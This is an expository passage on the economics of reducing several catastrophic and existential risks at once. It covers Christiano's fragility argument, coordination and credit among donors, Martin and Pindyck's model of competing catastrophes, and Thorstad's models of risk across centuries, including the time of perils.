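A better reason to pay little attention to the bleak case is that it may account for little of the future's expected value. Someone might be 99% sure that the world is fragile, with a hundred independent problems that each reduce the future's value by 10%, and give a 1% chance to a robust world with none of these problems. The future is worth about 38,000 times as much in the robust world. The robust world therefore accounts for about 99.7% of the expected value, so it should have most of the influence on decisions meant to protect that value.

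This defence gives a reason to act as if the world were robust, but not to believe that it is. Somebody who has fallen from a skyscraper should plan for a net below, because nothing they do matters otherwise, but they are still very likely to die. Christiano presented his argument as a reason to expect a fairly low risk from AI, and this defence doesn't support that conclusion.

The defence does change where the value of AI safety work comes from. Solving one of the hundred problems in the fragile world would raise the share of value left from about 0.0027% to 0.0030%, so nearly all the benefit of the work must come from worlds where AI is a serious danger and humanity handles most other dangers well. How likely such worlds are depends on specific evidence about AI. A general argument about how many terrible problems can exist is a weak substitute for that evidence, because AI is not a problem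 picked at random from a long list. Christiano also treated his argument as a starting point, and went on to estimate odds of about two to one that there is a non-trivial alignment problem.

Suppose the world is fragile, with little value left. Solving the first 50 of the hundred problems would raise the share of value that remains to only about half a percent. Solving 90 would raise it to 35%, and solving the last ten would add the other 65 points. Fragility alone therefore doesn't determine whether a donor should work on one of the problems, because the return also depends on whether others solve the rest. A donor who expected nobody else to help would do better to spend money on people alive today, while one who expected others to solve the other 99 could expect an enormous return.

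### Credit, and guessing what others will do

One reader answered Christiano by comparing existential risks to the tasks in Kremer's model. The reader gave the example of three certain catastrophes, where the outcome changes only if all three are prevented. On this view, the existence of other serious problems is a reason to make sure somebody is working on each one, not to give up on them all.

Credit is also hard to assign in the example. When one passer-by lifts a car and another pulls a trapped cyclist out from under it, the cyclist would have died if either had been absent. Each can truthfully claim to have saved a life, although together they saved only one. If three groups each prevent one of three otherwise certain catastrophes, each group can likewise claim to have saved the entire future.

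Economists' Shapley value is one way to share credit so that it adds up. With a 50% pandemic risk and a 10% nuclear risk, removing the nuclear danger adds 5 percentage points if the pandemic danger remains and 10 if somebody has removed it, for an average of 7.5. The same calculation for pandemics gives 47.5 points, and the two shares add up to the joint gain of 55. This is a reasonable way to divide a prize after the fact, but a funder who removes the nuclear danger will gain either 5 or 10 points, not 7.5, depending on what happens with pandemics.

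A single donor therefore has to guess how likely other people are to remove the remaining risks. If there are three catastrophes, each certain unless prevented, preventing one is worth the value of the whole future multiplied by the chance that other people prevent the other two. That chance is 25% if the other two efforts each have an independent 50% chance of success, and 1% if each has a 10% chance. It is higher if the efforts tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if both will succeed under a competent government and fail without one, and such a government is as likely to exist as not, the chance that both succeed is 50% instead of 25%.

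These guesses can become self-fulfilling. Kremer found a similar effect in education when employers have to judge skill by test scores. The skill of a worker's colleagues then depends partly on how much everyone else has studied. Since a skilled worker produces more alongside skilled colleagues, each person has more reason to study when others do, which Kremer calls strategic complementarity. If this effect is strong enough, two countries with identical people can settle at different levels of education, and a small subsidy can have a large effect because each person who studies in response gives others more reason to study.

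The same could happen to three donors who can each afford to remove one of the three certain catastrophes. Each will pay only if they expect the others to, so humanity survives if they all expect payment and dies out if they all expect nothing. In either case, no donor has a reason to change course alone. The donors could avoid extinction by each promising to pay on condition that the others do too. People face a similar problem in laboratory games where the smallest contribution sets everyone's reward.

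For smaller risks, the guess about what others will do matters much less. If two independent risks are each 10%, removing one raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 9 percentage points while the other remains, and by 10 once somebody has removed the other. At 50% each, the gains are 25 and 50 points, and at 90% they are 9 and 90. With 10% risks, a donor who would pay for a 10-point gain will almost always pay for a 9-point one, so pessimism about other people is not a good reason to do nothing. Kremer's result has a similar limit, because different levels of education cannot sustain themselves if the returns to education diminish throughout. The coordination problem is therefore serious mainly for people who think several risks are very large.

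Even then, no individual has to contribute to every task, and it makes sense for people to specialise. Somebody trained in virology can usually do more about pandemics than about AI, so they can focus on pandemics if they have some confidence that others will work on AI.

### What a high risk from AI does to other work

The same reasoning applies in reverse to someone who works on pandemics, poverty or animal welfare and thinks AI may soon destroy humanity. If the benefits of their work would all come after the dangerous period, its expected value is multiplied by the chance that humanity survives AI. The work keeps 90% of its value on Ord's estimate of that chance, and 10% for someone who puts the risk from AI at 90%.

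Benefits that come sooner lose less of their expected value. If a project would help the same number of people every year for twenty years, and there is a 50% chance that AI destroys humanity after ten years, the first ten years of benefits are safe and the last ten keep half their expected value. The project as a whole keeps 75%.

A good outcome with AI could also make other work less valuable, because a very capable and well-behaved AI might solve the same problems itself. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, and AI would then have a 50% chance of solving a particular problem without our help. Work on that problem whose benefits come after that point would keep 40% of its value, compared with 80% if we counted only the risk of catastrophe. This further reduction does not apply to dangers that come before such an AI, since an AI that arrives in fifteen years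 cannot prevent a pandemic in ten.

How much of a problem AI could solve by itself probably varies a lot from one problem to another. AI may be good at inventing malaria drugs, and nobody has an interest in using it to hinder that work. But in factory farming, meat companies can use AI to make their farms more profitable while others use it to develop alternatives to meat. New technology also doesn't remove legal or cultural obstacles, so AI should reduce the value of work on those obstacles less than the value of work on a purely scientific problem.

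Some of this work might even improve the outcome with AI. Systems for detecting new pathogens, and the international cooperation needed to run them, could plausibly help in an emergency involving AI. But a project designed to stop pandemics is unlikely to be the cheapest way to prepare for AI.

People can also easily become too confident that a single technology will decide everything. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism after a population collapse, or a world government that held all the major weapons. None of these happened, and people who spent those decades on ordinary diplomacy or public health did not waste their time. One failed prediction is little evidence about AI, but it is a reason not to treat every other project as worthless.

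A project that reduces one risk can keep most of its value while other risks remain, and still be the wrong choice because another project does more. Suppose that a million dollars would cut either the risk from pandemics by 0.02 percentage points or the risk from AI by 0.1 points, and that the two risks are independent and stand at 3% and 10%. After accounting for the chance that the other risk causes a catastrophe anyway, the pandemic project adds 0.018 points to humanity's chance of survival and the AI project adds 0.097. The AI project is more than five times as good, almost entirely because it removes five times as much risk for the same money. The risk from AI reduces the value of the pandemic project by only a tenth.

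## Cost-benefit theory: several catastrophes competing for one budget

The models so far show where a given budget does the most good. Economists also ask how large the budget should be, and they usually answer that society should carry out every project whose benefits exceed its costs. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, argue that this rule fails when society faces several catastrophes. Even if each of five catastrophes is worth averting on its own, it may be best to avert only three of them, and not necessarily the three with the highest benefit-cost ratios.

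The ordinary cost-benefit test works for something like a small dam, because the economy is about the same size whether or not anyone builds it. Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, had already questioned that assumption for global carbon targets. A programme that costs several percent of total consumption, or prevents the loss of a fifth of it, changes how much people have left for other purposes, and therefore what other programmes are worth.

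### Two projects that each pass the test

In Martin and Pindyck's model, a catastrophe destroys part of society's consumption but kills nobody. Society's willingness to pay, w, is the largest share of its consumption it would permanently give up, starting now, to avert the catastrophe. The cost, τ (tau), is the permanent tax on consumption that would just pay for averting it. If there were only one catastrophe, society should avert it whenever w is greater than τ.

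Willingness to pay depends on risk aversion, η (eta), which measures how much more a dollar matters to people when they are poorer. If consumption falls by half, the value of an extra dollar doubles when η is 1 and quadruples when η is 2. The utility of consuming C is C^(1−η)/(1−η), or the logarithm of C when η is 1. Martin and Pindyck mostly assume that η is above 1, since researchers in finance and macroeconomics usually put it between 2 and 5.

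In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a known future date unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption at that date, so both together would leave a quarter. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, now and at that date. With η at 2 and no discounting, welfare is minus the sum of 1/C over the two dates, where C is consumption.

| What society averts | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
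|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society would pay up to 40% of its consumption to avert either catastrophe while the other remains, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own if it costs 35%. After averting one, society would pay only a third of its remaining consumption to avert the other, which is less than the cost. Averting exactly one is therefore best, although averting both is still better than doing nothing. Society would pay up to 60% to avert both together, which is less than the 80% obtained by adding the two separate amounts.

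### How one catastrophe changes the value of averting another

Other catastrophes make people poorer in the future, which has two opposite effects on the value of averting a given catastrophe. A catastrophe that destroys half of consumption destroys fewer dollars' worth, but each lost dollar matters more. The second effect is larger than the first if η is above 1 and smaller if η is below 1. In the example, society would pay 33% to avert a catastrophe if it were the only one, and 40% if the other one were also coming.

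The next table shows how much future utility society gains by averting one of the two catastrophes, ignoring the cost.

| Risk aversion | Gain if the other catastrophe remains | Gain if society has averted the other | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Complements |
| η = 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Neither |
| η = 2 | 2 | 1 | Substitutes |

The gains in the first row are the same as in the earlier example of two independent 50% risks. So for people who are indifferent to risk, multiplying survival probabilities gives the same result as multiplying consumption losses. When η is above 1, the projects become substitutes because averting one catastrophe makes people richer and less in need of protection from the next.

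Paying for one project also counts against the second, because a society that has already given up a third of its consumption will find a further tax more painful. This effect is strongest if each project has a fixed price. Two bills of 35% of the original consumption would leave 30%, whereas two successive taxes of 35%, each levied on what remains, would leave about 42%.

Martin and Pindyck assume successive taxes, which they describe as the more cautious choice because it makes averting several catastrophes cheaper. They explain their result partly by the sacrifice that society makes for the first project. But under their assumptions, that sacrifice makes the second catastrophe and the second tax more painful in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. The second project fails because the first makes the future richer, however little the first costs. Even if averting the first catastrophe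 were free, which would raise welfare to −3, paying 35% to avert the second would lower it to −3.08.

### The rule for choosing

Martin and Pindyck's full model allows any number of catastrophes, which strike at random, independently and possibly more than once. Each one permanently removes a random share of consumption, which otherwise grows at a constant rate. To compare projects, they convert willingness to pay and cost into proportional changes in utility:

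B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1.

Society should then choose the set of catastrophes that maximises

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s),

taking both over the catastrophes in the set. Doing nothing scores 1. Martin and Pindyck summarise the rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". If society is certain to avert the first catastrophe, it should avert the second only if

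B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁.

In the two-catastrophe example, each project has a B of 0.67 and a K of 0.54, so B/K is 1.24. Once the first project is undertaken, the second would need a ratio of 1.67 to be worth adding.

The Bs already take the background into account. If L is the yearly damage that a catastrophe does to welfare, Martin and Pindyck's equations imply that

Bᵢ = Lᵢ / (δ + g(η − 1) − (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ)).

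Here g is the growth rate of consumption and δ is the rate of time preference, the rate at which society discounts future welfare just because it is in the future. For a catastrophe that strikes λ times a year on average and leaves a random fraction z of consumption, L is λ times the average of (z^(1−η) − 1). Each additional catastrophe makes the denominator smaller, which makes averting any of the others more valuable.

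Finding the best set of catastrophes to avert can mean checking every combination, all 128 of them if there are seven catastrophes. Picking the best single project first and then adding to it doesn't always work. Suppose averting one large catastrophe is worth half of consumption and costs a third, while averting each of two smaller ones is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. With η at 2, averting only the two smaller ones scores highest, at 1.41, compared with 1.37 for averting all three and 1.33 for averting only the large one.

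Small catastrophes can cause the same problem if there are enough of them. If averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should avert 17 of them when η is 2, but only 6 when η is 4. Martin and Pindyck (2014) explain in *Averting Catastrophes*, an earlier version of the paper, that someone who applied the ordinary test to a long enough list of such projects would approve them all and leave society with almost nothing to consume.

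The ordinary test is correct when η is exactly 1, and nearly correct when all the projects together are small compared with the economy. A referee pointed out that it would also be correct if catastrophes and taxes changed the growth rate of consumption instead of its level. Martin and Pindyck reply that a tax on the level is the conventional and more reasonable assumption. That seems right for something like a yearly vaccine budget, but less clearly so for a policy that restricts a whole technology.

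### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven catastrophes, with consumption growth and time preference both at 2% a year.

| Catastrophe | Average number per year | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Willingness to pay, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Climate | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
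| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

All seven projects pass the ordinary cost-benefit test at both levels of risk aversion, but society should not carry out all seven at either level. When η is 2, it should leave out the climate and earthquake projects. When η is 4, it should carry out the climate project but leave out those for bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. The climate project is added because a climate catastrophe is rare but severe, and higher risk aversion gives severe losses more weight.

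The other six catastrophes make a large difference to these figures. If the mega-virus were the only threat, the model would imply a willingness to pay of about 12.5% when η is 2 and 14.5% when η is 4, instead of 15.9% and 30.9%.

Time preference matters too, because the taxes start immediately while most of the losses come later. Martin and Pindyck find that society should avert all seven catastrophes only if both η and δ are low. Their formula gives the following sets of catastrophes to avert at three rates of time preference.

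| Time preference | Avert if η = 2 | Avert if η = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | All seven | No answer, because the expected loss is infinite |
| 2% | All except climate and earthquakes | Mega-virus, climate, nuclear terrorism, floods |
| 5% | Mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, floods, storms | Mega-virus, climate, nuclear terrorism |

Martin and Pindyck call their inputs speculative and largely illustrative, and the details do not deserve much confidence. They found no estimates of what it would cost to contain a mega-virus, so the 2% is a guess. For nuclear terrorism, they averaged two estimates, one implying 0.07 attacks a year and the other 0.005. Some exclusions are close. When η is 4 and time preference is 2%, storms would be among the catastrophes to avert if averting them cost 1.96% of consumption instead of 2%.

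The climate figures are even more fragile at that level of risk aversion. Martin and Pindyck assume that catastrophic warming causes a 20% loss, but the estimates they draw on range from 10% to 30%. At 23%, the expected loss would have been infinite and the rule would have produced no result. The claim that the projects interact is much better supported than any particular list of projects.

In the model, halving how often a catastrophe happens gives exactly half of B, but society would pay more than half of what it would pay to eliminate the catastrophe. For the mega-virus with η at 4, society would pay about 21% of its consumption to halve the frequency, compared with 31% to eliminate the virus. Removing the remaining risk is worth less because the first reduction has already made the future safer.

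### Catastrophes that kill

A severe pandemic might kill many people while barely changing what the survivors consume. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, extend their model to such events using the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate this value from what people accept for taking small risks of death, such as extra pay for a dangerous job. Most estimates are between 3 and 10 times a person's lifetime consumption, and Martin and Pindyck use 7.

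They then look for the fall in consumption that would be as bad as dying. If s is the value of a life as a multiple of lifetime consumption, death is equivalent to keeping a fraction

ε = [1 + s(η − 1)]^(1/(1−η))

of one's consumption. When s is 7 and η is 2, this is one eighth. A pandemic that killed 5% of the population would then be as bad as everyone losing 26% of their consumption.

They estimate what society would pay to eliminate two threats, pandemics and severe economic contractions. They assume one pandemic every 50 years on average, with an average death rate of about 4%. With η at 3, society would pay about 10% of its consumption to eliminate pandemics and about 23% to eliminate contractions. The background threat of contractions accounts for about 40% of the amount for pandemics, and the threat of pandemics accounts for about 13% of the amount for contractions.

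The rule that benefits add and costs multiply no longer holds once some catastrophes kill people, so a planner has to compare the welfare from each combination directly. Whether one catastrophe is worth averting can still depend on which others remain. Pindyck and Martin (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, consider a mega-virus and nuclear terrorism, each of which would cost 5% of consumption to avert. With η at 4, society would pay 6.3% to avert nuclear terrorism while the virus remains a threat, but only 5.0%, just enough to cover the cost, if there were no virus.

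The value of a statistical life is a questionable guide to mass death, as Martin and Pindyck acknowledge. By that measure, the lives of the whole US population are worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years. But even with s at 2 or 3, they find that society would pay 4% to 9% of its consumption to avoid pandemics, or $0.5 to $1.3 trillion a year for the United States in 2018. These figures are the most that would be worth paying, not estimates of what avoiding pandemics would cost. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, had a total budget of about $8 billion that year, so the case for spending more on pandemics holds even if s is far off.

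### Does the result apply to extinction?

The 2015 model cannot include extinction directly. When η is above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so any chance of losing everything makes the expected loss infinite. Society would then give up nearly all its consumption to remove even the smallest risk of extinction, and the model could not rank one such risk against another.

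The later model avoids the infinity but gives an implausible answer. Under its formula, the loss if everyone dies is 87.5% of consumption when η is 2, and 64% when η is 4. The second figure implies that human extinction would be no worse than everyone living on about a third of what they consume now. People's choices about small risks to their own lives provide very little evidence about the value of having any future generations, and Martin and Pindyck say they have nothing new to offer on how to value human life.

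People who survive a flood or a recession are poorer and have more to gain from further protection, whereas extinction leaves nobody to protect. A constant yearly risk of extinction that nobody can reduce therefore has the same effect on these calculations as a higher rate of time preference. With η at 2, the six other catastrophes raised the willingness to pay to avert the mega-virus from 12.5% to 15.9%. Adding a 1% yearly risk of extinction would lower it to about 12.1%.

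Two extinction risks interact in the opposite way to the catastrophes in Martin and Pindyck's example. Suppose that eliminating either of the two independent 50% risks discussed earlier costs 3% of consumption, and that society would pay 1% of consumption for every 10 percentage points added to its chance of survival. Eliminating one risk adds 25 points, worth 2.5% of consumption, so neither project is worth its cost alone. Eliminating both adds 75 points, worth 7.5%, and costs only about 6%. Judging the projects one at a time therefore leads to too little protection, whereas in Martin and Pindyck's example it led to too much.

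Extinction risks still compete for money, but this matters only if the projects are very expensive. With η at 2, a tax of 35% more than doubles the value of each remaining dollar, which is a strong reason to hesitate before imposing another tax. A tax of 0.1% raises that value by only about 0.2%. A government that had already spent 0.1% on preventing pandemics would therefore have almost no reason to reject a similar programme to prevent nuclear war because of its cost.

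## Models over time: risks that remain in later centuries

A programme that gets humanity safely through this century may do nothing about risks in the next one. Later generations will face their own risks, some from technologies not yet invented. For someone deciding what to do now, those risks are unsolved problems, much like a second catastrophic risk in the present.

### The same risk in every century

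Thorstad builds an argument on this in *High risk, low reward*. He starts with what he calls the Simple Model, which Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski originally developed. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, q, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − q) + v(1 − q)² + v(1 − q)³ + … = v(1 − q)/q.

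If q is 20%, the future is worth four centuries like this one. If q is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from q to (1 − f)q, and leaves all later centuries as they were. If humanity survives this century, it gets v for this century plus v(1 − q)/q for the rest, which adds up to v/q. So

value without the cut = (1 − q) × v/q,

value with the cut = (1 − (1 − f)q) × v/q,

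difference = fq × v/q = fv.

The result doesn't depend on the risk q. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and even eliminating it adds only v. Harris's intuitive explanation, in *Summary*, a short guide to Thorstad's paper, is that if the risk is high, humanity will probably not last long anyway, and if it is low, halving it doesn't remove much.

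The case for reducing risk looks weaker for pessimists when the cut is measured in percentage points. Lowering this century's risk by x is worth x × v/q, so one percentage point is worth 0.05v if q is 20% and v if q is 1%. This is complementarity between generations, meaning that later centuries are more worth reaching the safer they are.

In the Simple Model, a higher estimate of existential risk doesn't change the value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion. A pessimist has more risk to remove this century but also expects a shorter future afterwards, and the two effects cancel exactly because the model gives every century the same risk. If the risk is instead 20% this century and 1% in every later one, halving this century's risk is worth 10v, compared with 0.5v if the risk is 1% throughout. The value of a proportional cut therefore rises with the estimated risk this century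 and falls with the estimated risk in later centuries.

Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, say, fighting poverty. The Simple Model doesn't support that claim, but reducing risk can still be valuable under it, because v is the value of a whole century of human life. With a population of ten billion, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 100 billion years of life. Cutting it by one trillionth would be worth about one year, and Thorstad is surely right that lifting several people out of poverty could do more good.

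### If later centuries are worth more, or less

Future centuries may have larger populations and better lives. Thorstad considers linear growth, where the tenth century is worth ten times v, and quadratic growth, where it is worth a hundred times v. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth the following amounts.

| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
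| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v |

Growth increases the value of reducing a risk at every level of risk, but the increase is smallest for pessimists. With growth, most of the value lies in distant centuries, which pessimists don't expect humanity to reach.

Later centuries may also be less valuable if fewer people live in them. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, even without a catastrophe. Distant risks would then matter much less to today's decisions because few people would be alive to face them, but there would also be fewer future people to protect. Nobody can forecast fertility over many centuries with much confidence, so this projection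 is better treated as one scenario among several.

### How long a reduction lasts

The Simple Model assumes that work done now affects only this century's risk. That is too pessimistic for some kinds of work, since a treaty or a monitoring agency might last for several centuries. If a reduction by the fraction f lasts T centuries, it is worth

(v/q) × f/(1 − f) × [1 − (1 − (1 − f)q)^T].

A 10% reduction then has these values.

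| Duration | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.10v | 0.10v |
| 5 centuries | 0.35v | 0.49v |
| 10 centuries | 0.48v | 0.96v |
| 100 centuries | 0.56v | 6.6v |
| Forever | 0.56v | 11.1v |

Each extra century of protection adds less value than the one before, because it helps only if humanity has survived until then. A reduction that lasts ten centuries has most of the value of a permanent one if the risk is 20% per century, but less than a tenth if the risk is 1%.

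*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report by Arvo Muñoz Morán, treats this duration as a separate variable called persistence. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* summarises his results for 20 combinations of risk and growth in value. The combinations include risks that fall exponentially and value that grows quickly before levelling off. Making a reduction last longer has diminishing returns, so it does the most good for reductions that would otherwise fade quickly. Mitigation has very large value only if persistence is high, which he thinks may be implausible. He also calls for better evidence on how long the effects of real programmes last, without which it is hard to say which row of the table applies to any of them.

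Persistence and the other risks can together determine whether a programme is worth its cost. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its level. Thorstad recalculated their figures to allow for other risks. If the chance of biological extinction is 0.5% per century, his formulas give these costs per year of life saved.

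| Total risk per century | The cut lasts forever | The cut lasts one century |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $200 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $0.50 | $50 |

Thorstad compares such figures with about $100 per year of life for the best global health programmes. By that standard, the biosecurity programme is good value if the total risk is 1% and poor value if it is 20%, although it removes the same amount of biological risk in both cases. The programme's cost and effectiveness are invented round numbers, so the comparison doesn't show that real biosecurity work is too expensive. A measure that achieved the same reduction for a hundredth of the price would cost $10 per year of life even in the worst case.

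Bostrom's claim that removing a millionth of a percentage point of risk is worth a hundred million lives also assumes that humanity could last another billion years and that the reduction applies to the total risk over that time. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to stay below about two in a million. Thorstad points out that a single generation can't arrange this. A generation that runs a risk of one in ten takes as much risk as a hundred thousand generations that each run a risk of one in a million. Later generations would have to make sacrifices mainly for people not yet born, and nobody alive today could make them do so.

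### The time of perils

Many people who think existential risk is currently high expect it to fall. According to the time of perils hypothesis, humanity acquired the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, and it will be much safer once it has learned. If so, Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century would be too high for later centuries. Thorstad considers this hypothesis the best way to reconcile a high current risk with an astronomical value for reducing it.

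Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, with a risk of q in each. If V_safe is the value of the future after that period, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

fv[1 − (1 − q)^N] + fq(1 − q)^(N−1) × V_safe.

The first term is the benefit during the dangerous period, and it is never more than v. Any very large benefit has to come from the second term, which is the product of the risk removed now, the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, and the value of a safe future. For a 10% cut in a 20% risk, the formula gives the following values.

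| Dangerous centuries | Later risk of 1% | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 4 | 1.1v | 10v | 102v |
| 10 | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3.0v |

If humanity must survive three more centuries after this one, each with a 20% risk of catastrophe, before it is safe, its chance of doing so is 0.8³, or 51%. Today's work is then worth roughly half what it would be if the world became safe at the end of this century. If later generations halved the risk in each of those three centuries, the chance would rise to 73%, and today's work would be worth about 42% more. The remaining risks considerably reduce the value of present work, but remove nearly all of it only if the dangerous period is very long.

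Thorstad gives the example of someone with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the risk lasts a weekend and a long, happy life is likely to follow, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. If the risk lasts a year, that person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

Whether the dangerous period will be short is an empirical question, and Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for thinking it will be. One is that humanity will become wiser, for instance by acting more as a single community. But the largest countries each contain over 15% of the world's population, so their governments already have a large share of humanity to protect. Uniting the world would make them care more about global risks, but perhaps not the hundreds or thousands of times more that the argument requires.

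Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should devote more of their resources to safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this can eventually push the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas the dangers that worry pessimists most come from new technology. Research meant to improve safety can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also send them towards it. And the model describes what a society should spend on safety, but real governments have good reason to let other governments pay.

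Settling other planets would protect humanity against supervolcanoes and asteroids, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only one in ten thousand per century. A colony on Mars would help much less against a hostile AI or an engineered disease that people could carry there.

Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, because it raises too many questions for one paper, but the omission is large. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *time of perils*, drawing on a comment by Carl Shulman, suggests that aligned AI could block threats from misaligned AI and help enforce a ban on war with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Both suggestions are speculative, but unlike a general appeal to wisdom, they at least describe how the risk could fall far and stay low.

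The hypothesis that the dangerous period is short can also dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and a 95% chance to the Simple Model. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 8v, which is 80 times its value in the Simple Model alone. To bring the expected value close to the Simple Model's, a critic has to show that a short dangerous period is extremely improbable, and pointing out weaknesses in the arguments for it doesn't show that. But almost all of the 8v comes from a scenario with little evidence behind it, and it is reasonable to be uncomfortable letting such a scenario settle one's priorities.

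In all 20 of Muñoz Morán's scenarios for Rethink Priorities, the value of reducing risk is finite even over an infinite time, so a scenario with a minuscule probability can't outweigh all the others by offering an infinite gain. But a finite value could still be so large that a 1% chance of it determines whether reducing the risk is worthwhile.

### Several dangerous periods

Muñoz Morán also considers a future with more than one dangerous period, which he calls the Great Filters Hypothesis. The time of perils is then the special case with a single filter. He considers the general version more plausible, and it must be, since it includes the special case. Each additional filter reduces the value of getting through the present one. For example, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries at 20%. If three more such periods lie ahead, its chance of surviving them all is 26%, so today's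 work has about a quarter of the value it would have if the present period were the last. (This ignores the value of the calm centuries in between.)

Humanity might also have to go through the same dangerous period twice. A nuclear war or a pandemic could leave survivors but destroy so much knowledge and industry that their descendants would have to develop advanced AI all over again. Let p be the chance of extinction each time humanity goes through the period, and c the chance of such a setback after it gets through. The eventual chance of extinction, E, is then p + (1 − p)cE, which gives

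E = p/(1 − (1 − p)c).

If p is Ord's one in six, a 10% chance of a setback raises E from 16.7% to 18.2%, and a 50% chance raises it to 28.6%.

These additions can matter a lot for dangers that are unlikely to kill everyone. Ord puts the direct existential risk from nuclear war at about one in a thousand over the next century. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that a nuclear war sets humanity back after it has safely developed advanced AI, and a 10% chance that the second attempt at developing it then ends in extinction. This adds half a percentage point of risk, five times the direct risk.

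How dangerous a second attempt would be depends on what the first estimate meant. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% may think that luck will decide the outcome, in which case the second attempt is as dangerous as the first. Or they may think that aligning AI is either manageable or hopeless, but not know which. In that case, surviving once is strong evidence that it is manageable, and the second attempt adds little risk. Survivors might also recover the earlier solution, though much of it would be stored on devices that decay without maintenance or known only to a few specialists.

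In this model, making each attempt safer and preventing setbacks are substitutes, at least for moderate risks. If each attempt carries a 20% risk, removing a 10% chance of a setback lowers the eventual risk by 1.7 percentage points. If the risk of each attempt is already down to 10%, removing the same chance of a setback lowers the eventual risk by only 1.0 points, because trying again is less dangerous. Work on nuclear war can therefore complement AI safety work insofar as it prevents extinction directly, and substitute for it insofar as it prevents a second attempt.

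### Does risk reduction have increasing returns?

The value of a permanent reduction in risk grows faster than the reduction itself, because humanity's expected lifetime in centuries is roughly one divided by the risk per century. If the risk q is 20% in every century and each century is worth v, the future is worth 4v. Halving the risk for all time adds 5v, halving it again adds 10v, and halving it a third time adds 20v. In general, permanently cutting the risk by a fraction f adds f/(1 − f) × v/q, which rises without limit as f approaches 1.

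These returns are per unit of risk removed, not per dollar. If each halving of the risk costs the same, the return per dollar rises as the programme grows. If each halving costs twice as much as the one before, the return per dollar is constant, and if costs rise faster than that, it falls. The cheapest measures usually come first, so increasing returns per dollar are far from guaranteed. If the reduction lasts only one century, there are no increasing returns, because its value, fv, is proportional to its size.

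Where increasing returns exist, they support a large combined effort, but they don't make a small donor's contribution useless. A permanent cut of a hundredth of a percentage point is worth about 0.0025v if the risk is otherwise 20% and about 1v if others have already reduced it to 1%. A donor who expects later generations to reduce most of the risk therefore has up to 400 times as much to gain as one who expects them to do nothing.

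Separately, a higher risk strengthens the case for acting early. If a programme can permanently halve a 20% risk, starting it now adds 5v. Starting it a century later adds only 4v, because there is a one in five chance that humanity won't survive that long. If the risk were 1%, waiting would lose only 1% of the benefit. Thorstad likewise notes that a high risk weakens the case for saving resources for the future.

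But waiting may let people achieve more. In the same example, saving would beat halving the risk today if the fund could cut the risk by more than about 56% in a century. A 60% cut would add 6v. Increasing returns make saving more attractive, because a fund that grows enough to pay for two halvings a century from now would add 12v. The fund would have to keep its money and its purpose for a hundred years, though, and opportunities such as a treaty negotiation may disappear in the meantime.

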